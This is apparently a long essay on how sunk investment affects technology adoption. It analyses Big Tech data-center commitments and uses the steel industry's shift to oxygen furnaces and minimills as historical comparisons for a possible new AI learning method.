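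IEEFA, a research group that favors a faster move away from fossil fuels, estimates in *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) that with all ten plants, the project would draw about four times the peak electricity demand of New Orleans. The group warns that Entergy's other customers will have to pay for unneeded plants if demand for AI falls short of what Meta expects.

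How much Entergy's other customers would pay depends largely on the length of Meta's contract with Entergy, which IEEFA's announcement does not give. For example, if Entergy were recovering the $3 billion cost of a plant in equal parts over 30 years and Meta stopped paying after 12, $1.8 billion would remain. Other customers might get some use from the plant, since it can supply the wider grid, but they would be paying for far more capacity than they needed before Meta came. In *Meta hides data center info as it pushes more risks*, Arbaje (2026) accuses Meta of withholding information about the project while these customers take on more of the risk.

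This division of losses removes an obstacle to adopting a new method, because Meta has less reason to keep an inefficient one running if households and other businesses in Louisiana will pay part of the cost of stopping. The arrangement is bad for those customers, who have no say in which algorithm Meta uses.

### Debt, leases and purchase commitments

Hyperion's $12.31 billion is a small part of what Meta has promised to pay. At the end of September 2026, Meta had $355.7 billion of leases that had not yet begun and another $454.5 billion of commitments it could not cancel, according to *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026). Both figures had nearly doubled since March. Alphabet told investors that it had $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun, in addition to its $924 billion of purchase commitments.

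Press accounts have often confused leases, guarantees and power contracts with debt. *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026) separated them for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, using the filings available in July.

| | Borrowings | Leases not yet begun | Purchase commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total at the five companies | $430 billion | $821 billion | $829 billion |
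| What the company has received | Cash | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| What it owes | Repayment, usually with interest | Rent once the building is ready | Payment as goods or services arrive |
| When it enters the balance sheet | At once | When the lease begins | Generally on delivery |

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had added the last two columns together to get $1.65 trillion, which it called hidden debt. TechSpot's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, and other US tech giants are hiding $1.65 trillion* (2026) repeated the description. Both compared the sum with $1.35 trillion of debt that they said the companies had reported. Leung found that the $1.35 trillion was the companies' total liabilities, which include unpaid bills, taxes and wages. The $1.65 trillion was not hidden, since Leung could add it up from the companies' footnotes.

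A purchase commitment may be as hard for a company to get out of as a loan, although Leung is right about the labels. In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal counted about $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at nine companies. 凤凰网's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's article, divides this into $1.2 trillion of leases not yet begun and $1.9 trillion of purchase commitments and similar obligations, most of which the companies cannot cancel.

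The $3 trillion figure is rough. The nine companies include Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, which sell chips to some of the others, so the total probably counts some hardware twice, once when a chipmaker orders the parts and again when a customer orders the finished product. Companies also count in different ways, as Sean shows for the end of September.

| Company | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet begun | Method of counting |
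|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4 billion | $130.5 billion | Includes open purchase orders, and uses the maximum for long contracts whose price or volume can vary |
| Meta | $454.5 billion | $355.7 billion | Only commitments it cannot cancel, and the minimum where terms vary |
| Amazon | $254.4 billion | $164.9 billion | Leaves out ordinary orders that it can generally cancel, and uses the minimum where terms vary |

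Alphabet therefore leads the others partly because of its accounting. Microsoft did not publish a total for purchase commitments in the same quarter.

### What the contracts tie a company to

Most leases and power contracts oblige a company to pay for space or electricity, whatever it runs there. But Meta has agreements to buy clean energy for up to 25 years with no fixed or minimum volume. Alphabet's energy contracts, which run as late as 2054, are generally take-or-pay, so it owes a minimum payment even if it uses no electricity. Even take-or-pay contracts would discourage a company from adopting a new learning method only if the method needed very little electricity.

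Contracts for chips are more restrictive. findvalue23 describes a $20 billion package that Elon Musk's xAI announced in October 2025, in which a separate company buys Nvidia GPUs, pledges them as security to the lenders, and leases them to xAI for five years. If xAI replaced those GPUs with a different design, it would still have to pay for them. The lenders reportedly earn about 12.5 percent, nearly twice the rate on Hyperion's bonds. Some of that gap must reflect xAI's weaker finances, but chips are also poor security because they lose value quickly.

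Contracts for computing capacity fall in between. Much of what Meta has promised to buy is capacity in other companies' clouds, where the provider chooses and owns the machines. Meta can run a new algorithm on them, but it may have to wait for the provider to install a new kind of chip. Alphabet has supply agreements that reserve production capacity through 2032, and it might be able to use some of that capacity for a different chip if the same factories could make it.

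A signed order changes the calculation in the replacement rule. In the earlier example, the old machines cost $6 a unit to buy and $4 to run, and the new ones cost $5 in all. If a growing company has already ordered the old machines and cannot cancel, it owes the $6 either way. Running them costs another $4, while the new machines would cost another $5, so the company should take delivery and use the old ones. If it can cancel for a fee of $2, it should pay the fee and buy the new machines, for a total of $7 instead of $10. Canceling makes sense if the fee is below $5.

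Rapid growth therefore helps a new method less than one might expect from the spending totals, at least in the short term. Alphabet's purchase commitments include $213.4 billion due within 12 months, more than it expects to spend on capital equipment in all of 2026. Meta has $121.4 billion due in 2027, not far below its expected capital spending for this year. Some of this money will go to energy and cloud services, but the companies have clearly already ordered a large part of next year's capacity.

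The companies have promised much less for later years. Amazon's agreements to acquire property and equipment fall from $63.9 billion in 2027 to $25.2 billion in 2028. A new chip ready in 2028 would thus face far fewer signed orders than one ready next spring, unless Amazon signs many more contracts before then, which it probably will.

### What lenders and shareholders expect

Hyperion's bondholders rely on rent and Meta's guarantee. They do not need AI to be profitable as long as Meta can pay, and they have little reason to care which algorithm Meta uses. Many seem to have considered the risk of failure. The venture repays the bonds gradually instead of all at once in 2049, and MTS quotes one buyer who liked getting money back "even if AI/data centres have issues in the future".

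Amazon told shareholders in October 2026 that AWS could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars in revenue within five to ten years. Meta admitted to shareholders that Muse, its new AI model, needs a lot of computing power, but said it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. It said Muse could then make a profit once its sources of revenue had grown large enough (both quoted by Fitzgerald).

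Neither promise depends on transformers. Meta's depends on somebody finding much cheaper ways to run its models, and a new method that did this on existing machines would help Meta keep its promise. A method that needed different chips would be harder to explain to shareholders, because Meta would have to announce another round of spending before the previous one was complete.

It would also be harder to pay for. Fitzgerald calculates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together had $62.4 billion in free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) in the year to September 2026, down 70 percent from $209.1 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter, only Microsoft's was positive. Meta had still produced $12.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026).

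Besides its data center commitments, Meta has agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion to settle claims by American states, much of it over ten years, and it is appealing a $25 billion penalty in New Mexico (Rijo, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, 2026). Meta reported that its operating income fell 37 percent in the third quarter, as costs rose much faster than revenue (Meta, 2026). It now plans to raise cash by issuing non-voting stock (The Straits Times, *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*, 2026).

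A shortage of cash should do little to stop these companies from looking for a new method, since a research team costs very little next to $35 billion of capital spending in a quarter. It could even speed up the adoption of a method that saved money on their existing machines. A method that needs new chips would be harder to adopt, because the company would have to buy them while still paying for the old ones. In the opinion that IFR reported, Moody's analysts warned that large leases reduce a company's flexibility if industry conditions change quickly.

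Companies with weaker credit are less able to do this. TechSpot reports that S&P has cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, one notch above junk, and that Oracle's leases and purchase commitments have grown about thirtyfold in four years to $273.3 billion. Alphabet could probably borrow enough to pay for two generations of chips at once, while Oracle might have to wait until its existing contracts expire.

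## Steel, 1952–1974: replacing open-hearth furnaces with oxygen furnaces

When the oxygen furnace, which made steel much faster than the open-hearth furnace, went into service in Austria in 1952, steelmakers in other countries had already invested heavily in open-hearth furnaces. Economists have argued ever since about whether the large American companies switched too slowly. They also calculated what each type of furnace cost to build and run, which makes steel a good test of the replacement rule.

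### The two furnaces

A blast furnace turns iron ore into molten pig iron, which contains too much carbon to serve as steel. A second furnace removes the carbon. Until the 1950s this was usually an open-hearth furnace, in which steelmakers melted pig iron with scrap, iron ore and limestone. Time's *Fast Furnace* explains that oxygen from the ore combined with the carbon and went up the stack as carbon dioxide, while a limestone slag absorbed other impurities.

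The basic oxygen furnace, or oxygen furnace, blows a jet of pure oxygen into molten iron through a water-cooled pipe. A batch of steel takes about 45 minutes in an oxygen furnace, compared with six hours in an open hearth, according to Nakamura and Ohashi's *Technology Adoption, Learning by Doing, and Productivity* (2005).

The early oxygen furnaces made small batches, so at first they raised output by less than their shorter batch times suggest. *Scale and Process Innovation* (Buzacott, 1980), a study of Canadian steelmakers, lists 40-ton oxygen furnaces that started up in 1954 and 275-ton open hearths from only a few years earlier. At 45 minutes a batch, one of the oxygen furnaces would have made about 53 tons an hour. At six hours a batch, one of the open hearths would have made about 46. The lead grew as engineers built bigger oxygen furnaces. Invention & Technology's *Basic-Oxygen Steel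 Making Vessel* reports that the new process made nearly three times as many tons per hour as the open hearth.

The oxygen furnace also needed fewer workers, but it was less flexible in its mix of pig iron and scrap. Pig iron makes up about 72 percent of what goes into a modern one, according to *The United States Steel Industry and Its International Rivals*, a staff report to the Federal Trade Commission (Duke, Johnson and colleagues, 1977). An open hearth could take more scrap, which was an advantage when scrap was cheap.

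### The charge of lethargy

A small Michigan company was the first in the United States to install oxygen furnaces, in 1954. The two largest producers, U.S. Steel and Bethlehem, followed in 1963 and 1964. *The Decline of the Integrated Steel Industry* (Simcoe 2016) reports that oxygen furnaces made 17 percent of American steel and 55 percent of Japanese steel by 1965. The American share was still lower in 1970, at 48 percent compared with Japan's 79 percent.

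In *Big Steel, Invention, and Innovation*, Adams and Dirlam (1966) tested the idea, which economists trace to Joseph Schumpeter, that large firms innovate fastest. They observed that the largest American steelmakers had been the slowest to adopt the oxygen furnace in the early years, and called this "innovative lethargy". They thought the delay was expensive, because they estimated that the oxygen furnace cost $5 a ton less to run. Time made a similar complaint in 1966, writing that the "cost of complacency" was still troubling the industry, but it also reported that steelmakers were by then taking up new methods faster than at any time since the turn of the century.

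Simcoe's example of the delay is a $200 million open-hearth shop that Bethlehem built at Sparrows Point, Maryland, in 1958, four years after the Michigan company had shown that the oxygen furnace worked in America. The shop was part of an expansion announced in 1956. According to ASM International, a society of materials engineers, Bethlehem planned to raise its capacity from 20 million to 23 million tons a year, with 2 million of the increase at Sparrows Point. Bethlehem had to buy additional furnaces of some kind for this expansion, so the money already spent on its old ones doesn't explain why it chose open-hearth furnaces again.

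### What replacing a furnace would have saved

Tarr, who also worked on the Federal Trade Commission report, answered the charge by distinguishing replacement investment from expansion investment. His work and the report both use a cost model by Vaughan and Russell of Resources for the Future. In the model, an oxygen furnace saved at most $1.10 a ton in running costs compared with a new, efficient open hearth. Building an oxygen furnace cost $18 per ton of yearly capacity, in 1968 dollars.

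An owner who scrapped a new open hearth would therefore have spent $18 to save at most $1.10 a year. Over 20 years the savings come to at most $22, a return of about 2 percent a year. The table repeats the calculation for Adams and Dirlam's estimate of a $5 saving and for the saving that would have returned 10 percent. The figures are for a furnace that runs at full capacity for 20 years and is then worth nothing.

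| Saving per ton | Total saved over 20 years | Yearly return on $18 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.10 (Vaughan and Russell's maximum) | $22 | 2% |
| $2.11 | $42 | 10% |
| $5 (Adams and Dirlam) | $100 | 28% |

American companies should have replaced their open hearths as fast as they could if Adams and Dirlam's $5 figure was right, but they would have earned more by putting the money in a bank if the true figure was near $1.10.

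The lower figure looks more reliable, since it comes from a detailed model and Duke and colleagues compare it directly with the $5. Two engineers at U.S. Steel reached the same conclusion about modern open hearths, though their employer was one of the companies accused. Vaughan and Russell's $1.10 applies when scrap costs 40 percent more than molten iron. When scrap was cheap enough, the oxygen furnace cost over $7 a ton more to run than the open hearth, so keeping some open hearths hedged a company against changes in the scrap market. *Productivity, Capital Utilization, and Intra-firm Diffusion*, a study of Japanese plants, found that the old furnaces were also worth keeping because they responded better to swings in demand.

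The calculation gives a much weaker case for keeping an old open hearth, which needed more repairs and so had higher avoidable costs. Bethlehem seems to have understood the difference. Its first oxygen furnaces at Sparrows Point, in 1964, replaced open hearths that were 40 years old. It kept the shop from 1958, and the plant went on making open-hearth steel for another 30 years, according to a photo caption on the hobby blog Towns and Nature (2021). U.S. Steel is harder to defend, because until 1979 it ran a plant at Youngstown, Ohio, with open-hearth furnaces and finishing mills dating from as early as 1900, according to Advanced Materials & Processes (2016).

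Bethlehem's labor contract also weakened the case for replacing its open-hearth furnaces. Simcoe writes that after a strike in 1956, the company guaranteed the steelworkers' union that new technology would not reduce the number of employees, so Bethlehem would have kept paying many of the workers an oxygen furnace did not need.

### Why new open hearths were a mistake

The costs are very different for a plant that has not been built yet. Duke and colleagues reproduce a 1965 comparison of new plants with a capacity of a million tons a year. Under five assumptions about the prices of ore, coal, scrap and energy, total costs were 3 to 8 percent higher with open hearths than with oxygen furnaces, even though the open hearths were an improved type that also used blown oxygen. Two studies for the United Nations, in 1959 and 1962, advised against building more open hearths.

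Tarr concludes that nobody should have built a new open hearth after 1956. He accepts that the oxygen furnace was not commercially proven until 1959, but argues that companies should have been considering it by 1956, when it had been running on a commercial scale for four years. By this standard Bethlehem's new shop was a mistake, though a more forgivable one than its opening date suggests. Bethlehem announced the plan in 1956, when only one small American company had used the new furnace, for about two years.

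### Tarr's index

To compare countries without marking down those whose steel industries grew slowly, Tarr divided the growth in each country's oxygen-furnace capacity by the growth in its total steel capacity. He estimated capacity from output in boom years. A country that added 10 million tons of total capacity and 8 million tons of oxygen-furnace capacity would score 80 percent.

| Country | 1956–64 | 1964–74 |
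|---|---|---|
| United States | 131.8% | 356.1% |
| Austria | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Japan | 61.3% | 99.7% |
| West Germany | 36.9% | 197.5% |
| France | 34.8% | 187.4% |
| Soviet Union | 8.9% | 53.9% |

The United States has the highest score in both periods. Tarr takes this as evidence that American managers made efficient decisions, and that other countries had larger shares of oxygen steel mainly because their industries grew faster.

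A score above 100 percent means that output from other furnaces fell. For every ton that American steel output grew from 1964 to 1974, output from oxygen furnaces rose by 3.56 tons and output from all other furnaces fell by 2.56 tons. The American score is so high partly because total output grew little. If two countries each build 30 million tons of oxygen capacity, and total capacity grows by 30 million tons in the first and 10 million in the second, the first scores 100 percent and the second 300 percent. The second country has closed 20 million tons of old furnaces, but it has not made better decisions about expansion.

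Tarr acknowledges that replacement inflates the index and that no country could exceed 100 without it. This is a problem for his argument, because he has just shown that replacing a new open hearth did not pay. Part of the American score may reflect the sensible retirement of worn-out furnaces, but the index doesn't distinguish this from wasteful replacement. It also gives lower scores to countries that expanded with electric furnaces, which could be a good choice where scrap was cheap.

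Individual bad decisions don't show up in the index either. Bethlehem opened its $200 million open-hearth shop in the middle of the first period, and the United States still scored highest, because closing old open hearths elsewhere offsets building new ones. The index also doesn't measure timing within a period. An industry that built all its oxygen furnaces in 1964 would score the same as one that had built them in 1957, and U.S. Steel and Bethlehem built their first ones in 1963 and 1964. The index is therefore good evidence against the claim that American industry as a whole met its growth with obsolete furnaces, but it provides little evidence about whether the two largest companies were late.

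Some low scores have a technical explanation. France, Belgium and Luxembourg used local ore high in phosphorus, and the version of the oxygen furnace that could handle it arrived about two years after the original. All three scored below 35 percent in the first period and above 160 percent in the second.

### Japan's fast growth

In Japan, the oxygen furnace's share of steel output rose from 4.1 percent in 1957 to 83.4 percent in 1968. The industry grew 15.2 percent a year over that period, according to Nakamura and Ohashi's plant-by-plant study of the change.

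Growth at that rate would have greatly changed the industry's mix of furnaces even if no old ones had been scrapped. American growth was far slower. Tarr's figure for 1956–64 and Simcoe's share for 1965 together imply less than 2 percent a year. The table shows the share oxygen furnaces would have reached if they had supplied all the growth from 1956 in the United States and 1957 in Japan, while every other furnace kept running.

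| | Share if oxygen furnaces supplied all growth | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1965 | About 14% | 17% |
| Japan, 1965 | About 69% | 55% |
| Japan, 1968 | About 80% | 83.4% |

By this rough measure, growth can account for the whole gap between the two countries in 1965. Japan even used oxygen furnaces somewhat less than its growth would have allowed, because in the early years it was still adding other kinds of furnace. It caught up partly by closing open hearths, whose share of output fell from 87.2 percent in 1956 to 7.5 percent in 1968. Open-hearth tonnage fell by more than half, even though total output more than quadrupled. Japan's rapid change therefore also involved a good deal of replacement, which Tarr's calculation from American costs does not explain.

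A cheap licence may have helped the Japanese steelmakers. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry had them negotiate with the patent holder as a single buyer, and they got the technology for $1.4 million. That came to less than half a cent per ton of steel made under the licence, while North American companies were asked for 15 to 25 cents or more. A royalty of 25 cents could have made it unprofitable to scrap a good open hearth. If Vaughan and Russell's saving of $1.10 a ton did not already allow for the royalty, paying it would have cut the saving to 85 cents, or $17 over 20 years, less than the $18 investment.

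The royalty mattered much less to a company building a new plant. It would have cancelled a 3 percent cost advantage only if steel cost about $8 a ton to make, and Vaughan and Russell put the cost of molten iron alone at about $54 a ton. So the licence probably did more to speed up replacement in Japan than to determine what companies built when they expanded. Nakamura and Ohashi believe that the ministry's bargaining encouraged adoption, but they say they cannot tell what would have happened without it.

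### The drop in productivity after switching

Japanese plants that switched also lost useful experience, which the replacement rule does not account for. Operators learned through practice how to control the temperature of the metal, how often to do maintenance and when to overhaul the furnace, but what they had learned on an open hearth was of little use on an oxygen furnace. Nakamura and Ohashi estimate that each doubling of a plant's past output raised what an open hearth could produce from the same inputs by about 37 percent. They found no sign that plants owned by the same company learned from each other.

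By one estimate, a plant's productivity fell by about 14 percent when it adopted the oxygen furnace and took about three years to recover. Another statistical method gives a drop of 58 percent, but the study favors the smaller figure. Productivity here excludes the direct contribution of equipment, fuel and labor, so a plant could make more steel after switching even while this measure fell. The gain from the oxygen furnace's much higher output from the same capacity was far larger than the loss of experience.

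The loss seems to have affected when plants switched more than whether they did. More productive plants were more likely to adopt oxygen furnaces, and they tended to switch just after their productivity with open hearths had peaked. This goes against the theory that the companies most skilled in an old technology will keep it longest.

Nakamura and Ohashi also simulate what would have happened if the same plants had instead bought open hearths of the same size at the same times. In the simulation, steel output grows by only 2.3 percent a year. They advise caution, because companies without the new furnace would probably have expanded their open hearths earlier and by more. The result still suggests that oxygen furnaces made some of Japan's fast growth possible, while that growth gave companies many occasions to buy them.

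The furnace itself also improved with experience. *Effects of Re-invention on Industry Growth and Productivity* (Nakamura and Ohashi, 2011) studies two modifications by a Japanese steel company that made the Austrian design more efficient. A company that waited could buy a better furnace than the first adopters had, so some delay may have been sensible even for a company that expected to switch eventually.

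### Growth and attitude

A 1974 study of the oxygen furnace in 11 countries by Meyer and Herregat found that the strongest single influence on adoption was how fast the steel industry was expanding. According to the summary in *Company Size, Age and Innovation Activity in the Steel Industry* (Maly, 1987), the study concluded that most of the differences between companies and countries came from economic conditions, but some came from the style and motivation of managers.

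Comparing two Canadian steelmakers, Dofasco and Stelco, may help show the influence of managers, because their works were about a mile apart in Hamilton, Ontario. Dofasco ordered its first oxygen furnaces in 1953 and closed its last open hearth in 1960. Stelco must have known about this, yet it added an open hearth as late as 1961 and had no oxygen furnace until 1971. Buzacott reports a general feeling that Stelco's management was more conservative than Dofasco's.

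However, Stelco made 1.26 million tons of steel in 1951 and Dofasco only 0.35 million, so a pair of 40-ton furnaces could transform Dofasco but would have made little difference to Stelco. From 1956 to 1961, Dofasco's output rose by 79 percent and Stelco's by 3 percent. Buzacott also points out that the companies adopted other innovations, such as continuous casting, at similar times. If Stelco's managers had simply disliked anything new, we would expect Stelco to have adopted those later too.

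Slow growth explains less about Stelco's choices after 1961, when its output rose by 55 percent in five years. It got more steel from its existing shops, partly by fitting the open hearths with equipment for blowing oxygen. Its 1961 furnace also went into an existing shop, which was probably cheaper than building a new oxygen plant. Owning old equipment can therefore lead even an expanding company to add more of the same kind, if the new unit can share a building, cranes and staff with the old ones.

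Oster (1982), in *The Diffusion of Innovation among Steel Firms*, compared individual plants belonging to several large American companies. This is a better test than comparing countries or whole companies, since the oxygen furnace could be a good investment for some of a company's plants and a poor one for others. Oster found that adoption depended on how profitable the new furnace would be given a plant's features, as the replacement rule would predict. But larger companies were also slower to adopt it. Adams and Dirlam may therefore be partly right, whether the cause was complacency or the ordinary slowness of a big organization.

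The Soviet Union shows that growth does not guarantee adoption. By 1956 it was making steel commercially in a modified oxygen furnace, and it was building a great deal of new capacity, yet its plan for 1959 to 1965 gave 79 percent of the new capacity to open hearths. A. F. Myrtsymov, the Soviet representative on the United Nations steel committee, attacked the plan in a Soviet trade journal in 1961, and the argument reached Khrushchev. Tarr found that adoption scores were generally lower in countries with central planning or state-owned steel companies, although he could not separate the two effects cleanly. A few privately owned industries that replaced a lot of capacity had high scores, which exaggerate the effect of ownership.

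Differences in growth probably explain most of the gap between the United States and Japan, and managers' attitudes probably explain some of the delay at the largest American companies. But slow growth also limited how much bolder managers could have achieved. If Bethlehem had used oxygen furnaces for the whole expansion it announced in 1956, they would have supplied 3 million of its 23 million tons, or 13 percent. The other 87 percent would still have come from furnaces it already owned, many of which were worth keeping until they wore out.

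## Steel, 1963–2002: small electric mills enter against integrated plants

An oxygen furnace was useful only to a company that had a blast furnace or could afford to build one, so existing steelmakers largely determined how fast oxygen furnaces spread. They had much less control over the spread of minimills, small plants that make steel from scrap, which started to appear around the same time. Minimills made it possible for new companies to enter the industry, and by 2002 they had about half of the American market.

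### What a minimill is

An integrated plant makes steel from iron ore and coal, using a blast furnace and an oxygen furnace. A minimill melts scrap in an electric arc furnace, which heats the metal with a powerful current. Both then cast and roll the steel into products. Because scrap is already metal, a minimill needs no blast furnace and no ovens to prepare coal for one.

Before the 1960s, steelmakers used electric furnaces mainly for specialty steels. Tang and Zannetos explain in *Strategic Implications of Critical Fixities Under Continuous Technological Change* that the furnaces then became much larger, and a plant making slightly less than a million tons a year could produce ordinary steel economically. Minimills combined electric furnaces with cheap scrap and continuous casting, which shapes molten steel directly instead of letting it set into ingots first.

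The table compares average plants between 1963 and 2002, in 1997 dollars, using census data from *Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013). The asset figures stop in 1992, so the last row is approximate.

| | Integrated plant | Minimill |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $690 million | $103 million |
| Shipments per year | $647 million | $153 million |
| Workers | 3,062 | 633 |
| Assets per dollar of yearly shipments | $1.07 | $0.67 |

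A newcomer could therefore enter with about a seventh of the capital needed for an integrated plant. The minimill's smaller size explains only part of this difference, because it also needed less capital for each dollar of steel it sold.

### From joists to sheet steel

The best-known entrant, Nucor, began as a steel customer that made joists, the frames that hold up roofs and floors. According to Nucor's *The Evolution of America’s Leading Steelmaker & Recycler*, it opened its first minimill in 1969 to supply its joist factories and soon began selling steel to other companies. By 1981 it had four minimills.

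Minimills started with bars and other thick products that did not need high-quality steel. Their share of hot-rolled bars, plates and structural shapes rose from 24 percent in 1977 to 40 percent in 1982 and 81 percent in 2002. Their share of the whole industry grew more slowly. Tang and Zannetos put it at about 2 percent of the market in 1960 and 20 percent of capacity in 1984.

The market for sheet steel, which is used in cars and appliances, was much harder to enter. Sheet had to be of the highest quality, and ASM International reports that the large steelmakers thought companies relying on scrap could not make it. Nucor entered by buying a new German machine that cast slabs only two inches thick. A thin slab needs less rolling to become sheet, so the plant could be much smaller.

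Nucor's plant at Crawfordsville, Indiana, cost $300 million and was the first to use thin-slab casting commercially. Nelson reports in *Company profile* that even the supplier of the casting machine doubted the plant would break even quickly. It opened in 1989 and at first lost as much as $1 million a week, while larger producers scoffed at the process, according to a newspaper report quoted in AIST's *Nucor Crawfordsville* (2019). Nucor had studied thin-slab casting for about six years before building the plant, and the plant took another year to become really profitable, according to Recycling Today's *Cutting Edge Steel Maker*. Nucor opened two more sheet mills, in 1992 and 1996, but minimills still made only about 15 percent of American sheet in 1997. Their share grew substantially after that.

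### What the integrated producers did

The integrated steel companies mostly retreated, and the number of integrated mills fell from 53 in 1960 to 33 in 1983. *The Basic Steel Industry* (Cyert and Fruehan, 1996), a report for the Commerce Department, describes how the companies closed inefficient plants, moved to more complex products and invested what they could in continuous casters. One or two were building their own minimills by then.

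Some large companies already had electric furnaces. About 9 percent of the firms in Collard-Wexler and De Loecker's data owned both kinds of plant, and these firms produced 43 percent of the industry's output. But owning the equipment was not enough to match the newcomers. Tang and Zannetos report that Bethlehem's electric furnace shop at Steelton needed seven hours of labor per ton of steel, while Chaparral, a nonunion minimill company, needed 1.9. They blame Bethlehem's strict work rules.

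*Commitment to a Process Innovation* (Ghemawat, 1993) models the decisions of Nucor and USX, the parent of U.S. Steel, on whether to adopt thin-slab casting. The model suggests that incumbents tend to trail entrants when a new process lowers the minimum size of a plant. But the paper's evidence from the two companies indicates that each company's existing commitments may have mattered more than how it expected the other to react. This supports the idea that past investment slowed the incumbents, though Nucor did not have to wait for them.

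Tang and Zannetos offer a more sympathetic explanation for the delay, which is that a company may be right to wait for better machines even if its old plant runs at a loss. In 1986, they thought buying casters for ordinary slabs would do long-term harm because machines that cast sheet directly were five to ten years away. They admitted that American steelmakers probably could not wait that long.

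The steelmakers bought the slab casters, which turned out to be sensible. In 2002 Nucor started up a machine for casting sheet directly, but after more than two decades of effort it says the process never became commercially viable. A steelmaker that had waited for direct sheet casting would have gone without a modern caster for decades.

### How much of the productivity gain came from minimills

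Collard-Wexler and De Loecker used census records of individual plants from 1963 to 2002 to estimate how minimills affected the industry's productivity. They define productivity as the output a plant produces beyond what would be expected from its labor, materials and equipment.

Sheet sells for more than bars, so a sheet plant can look more productive merely because its product is expensive. To measure quantities rather than sales, they first adjusted each plant's sales for the prices of its products, and its spending on materials for the prices of its inputs.

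Collard-Wexler and De Loecker then estimated how output depends on inputs. This is difficult because managers of productive plants tend to hire more people and buy more materials, and because unproductive plants close and drop out of the data. They used each plant's investment to infer how productive its managers knew it to be, and adjusted for the likelihood that it would close. They found that minimills were on average 7.5 percent more productive than integrated plants. A simpler estimate without these two corrections gives a difference of only about 2 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

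The gap was just as large, though less certain, between minimills and integrated plants that belonged to the same company in the same year, which suggests that better management doesn't explain it.

The whole industry's productivity rose by 22 percent between 1963 and 2002. The table divides up the gain.

| Source of the gain | Share |
|---|---|
| Output moved from integrated plants to minimills | 23% |
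| Minimills became more productive | 28% |
| Output moved between integrated plants, including through openings and closures | 30% |
| Individual integrated plants improved | 19% |

In the abstract of the published version, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2015) attribute a third of the gain to minimills displacing the older technology. The 2013 version gives the same share in its abstract but 23 percent in its detailed results, with a margin of error from 17 to 32 percent. The 23 percent figure seems safer to use.

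Even 23 percent may be too high. Suppose minimills are 10 percent more productive than integrated plants and their share of output rises from 10 to 50 percent. The industry's productivity rises by 4 percent, all of it because of displacement. But the formula also attributes 4 points to displacement if minimills instead stay at 10 percent of output and the integrated plants catch up. By 2002 the integrated plants had caught up, so some of the 23 percent probably came from their improvement.

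The 30 percent from changes among integrated plants came largely from closures. Integrated plants that made bars competed directly with minimills, and many shut down. Those that made sheet were more productive to begin with, so the average for integrated plants rose as the bar makers closed. Of the integrated plants operating in 1963, one that made only sheet was 31 percentage points more likely to be open in 2002 than one that made only bars. This estimate is based on 78 plants. It falls to 22 points and becomes statistically uncertain when adjusted for each plant's capital and productivity.

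Collard-Wexler and De Loecker attribute 81 percent of the gain, every row except the last, to the arrival of minimills. This assumes that minimills caused the changes among the integrated plants. Foreign competition must have closed some plants too, and they calculate that it could explain up to a third of the industry's productivity growth. But imports of bars and sheet rose by similar amounts, so imports do not explain why the bar makers in particular closed.

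### Why integrated plants survived

For most of the period, minimills could not make good enough sheet steel. They melted scrap, which contains copper and other metals that are hard to remove, while integrated plants started with ore. Integrated producers therefore faced little competition from minimills in the large sheet market and had time to close their worst plants.

Sunk costs also helped the integrated plants. Mark Millett, who ran the minimill company Steel Dynamics, complained in 2020 that "capital intense steelmaking assets tend to linger" (quoted in Fastmarkets' *SSS 2020*). He was talking about his competitors, but the replacement rule predicts the same for blast furnaces that are already paid for.

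The minimills' cost advantage also comes and goes. Triplett and Smith (2019) placed their costs at the plant only in the middle of the industry's range that year. CRU's *US mini-mills are typically higher cost* explains that minimills usually buy their raw materials month by month, so their costs rise and fall quickly with market prices, while integrated producers' costs are steadier.

By 2017 only nine integrated mills were left in the United States, and they made about a third of its steel, according to Shortform's *History of Steel Innovation Shows Market Disruption*. U.S. Steel is still investing in one of its integrated plants near Pittsburgh, where it plans to replace a rolling line dating from 1938 (AIST's *U.S. Steel’s New HSM to Offer Capability Boost* (2026)). The Canadian producer Algoma is instead replacing its blast furnace with two electric furnaces, and it sped up the change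 because of American trade policy (AIST 2026).

### What low entry costs changed

When a better method needs little capital, outsiders can adopt it, so how fast it spreads doesn't depend only on whether incumbents are willing to use it. U.S. Steel could put off buying an oxygen furnace for years, mainly hurting itself, but it could not stop Nucor from building a minimill. The incumbents also lost income whether or not they changed anything, because the inflation-adjusted price of steel fell by half between 1982 and 2000.

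Cheap entry also let many companies try the method. From 1983 to 1992, 43 minimills opened and 26 closed. The method kept spreading because other companies replaced those that failed.

But minimills spread slowly, taking more than 40 years from the first commercial one in the late 1950s to reach half of the market. By contrast, oxygen furnaces, which established steelmakers mostly bought, made 48 percent of American steel 16 years after the country's first one started up. Incumbents already had customers and the rest of the plant, while newcomers had to build mills one at a time and learn to make each product. If incumbents are willing, they may well spread a new method faster than outsiders can.

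### Whether an AI entrant would have the same advantages

A learning method that needed very little compute would open AI to newcomers as the electric furnace opened steel, but Nucor could also buy almost everything else it needed, and sell its steel, on open markets. Scrap was so plentiful that the United States exported more of it than of any other steel product. Customers were easy to win because, as Cyert and Fruehan point out, most buyers of basic steel choose by price. Nucor's own joist factories also served as a first customer.

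An AI start-up might not be able to buy the data it needs. A method that learned from few examples, as brains do, would reduce this problem, but it could still need records of how people use AI at work, which established companies collect and have little reason to sell. The start-up could also have trouble reaching some customers. A software developer can easily switch to a different model, much as a builder can buy bars from a different mill, but an office worker who uses whatever assistant comes with the company's email is harder to reach.

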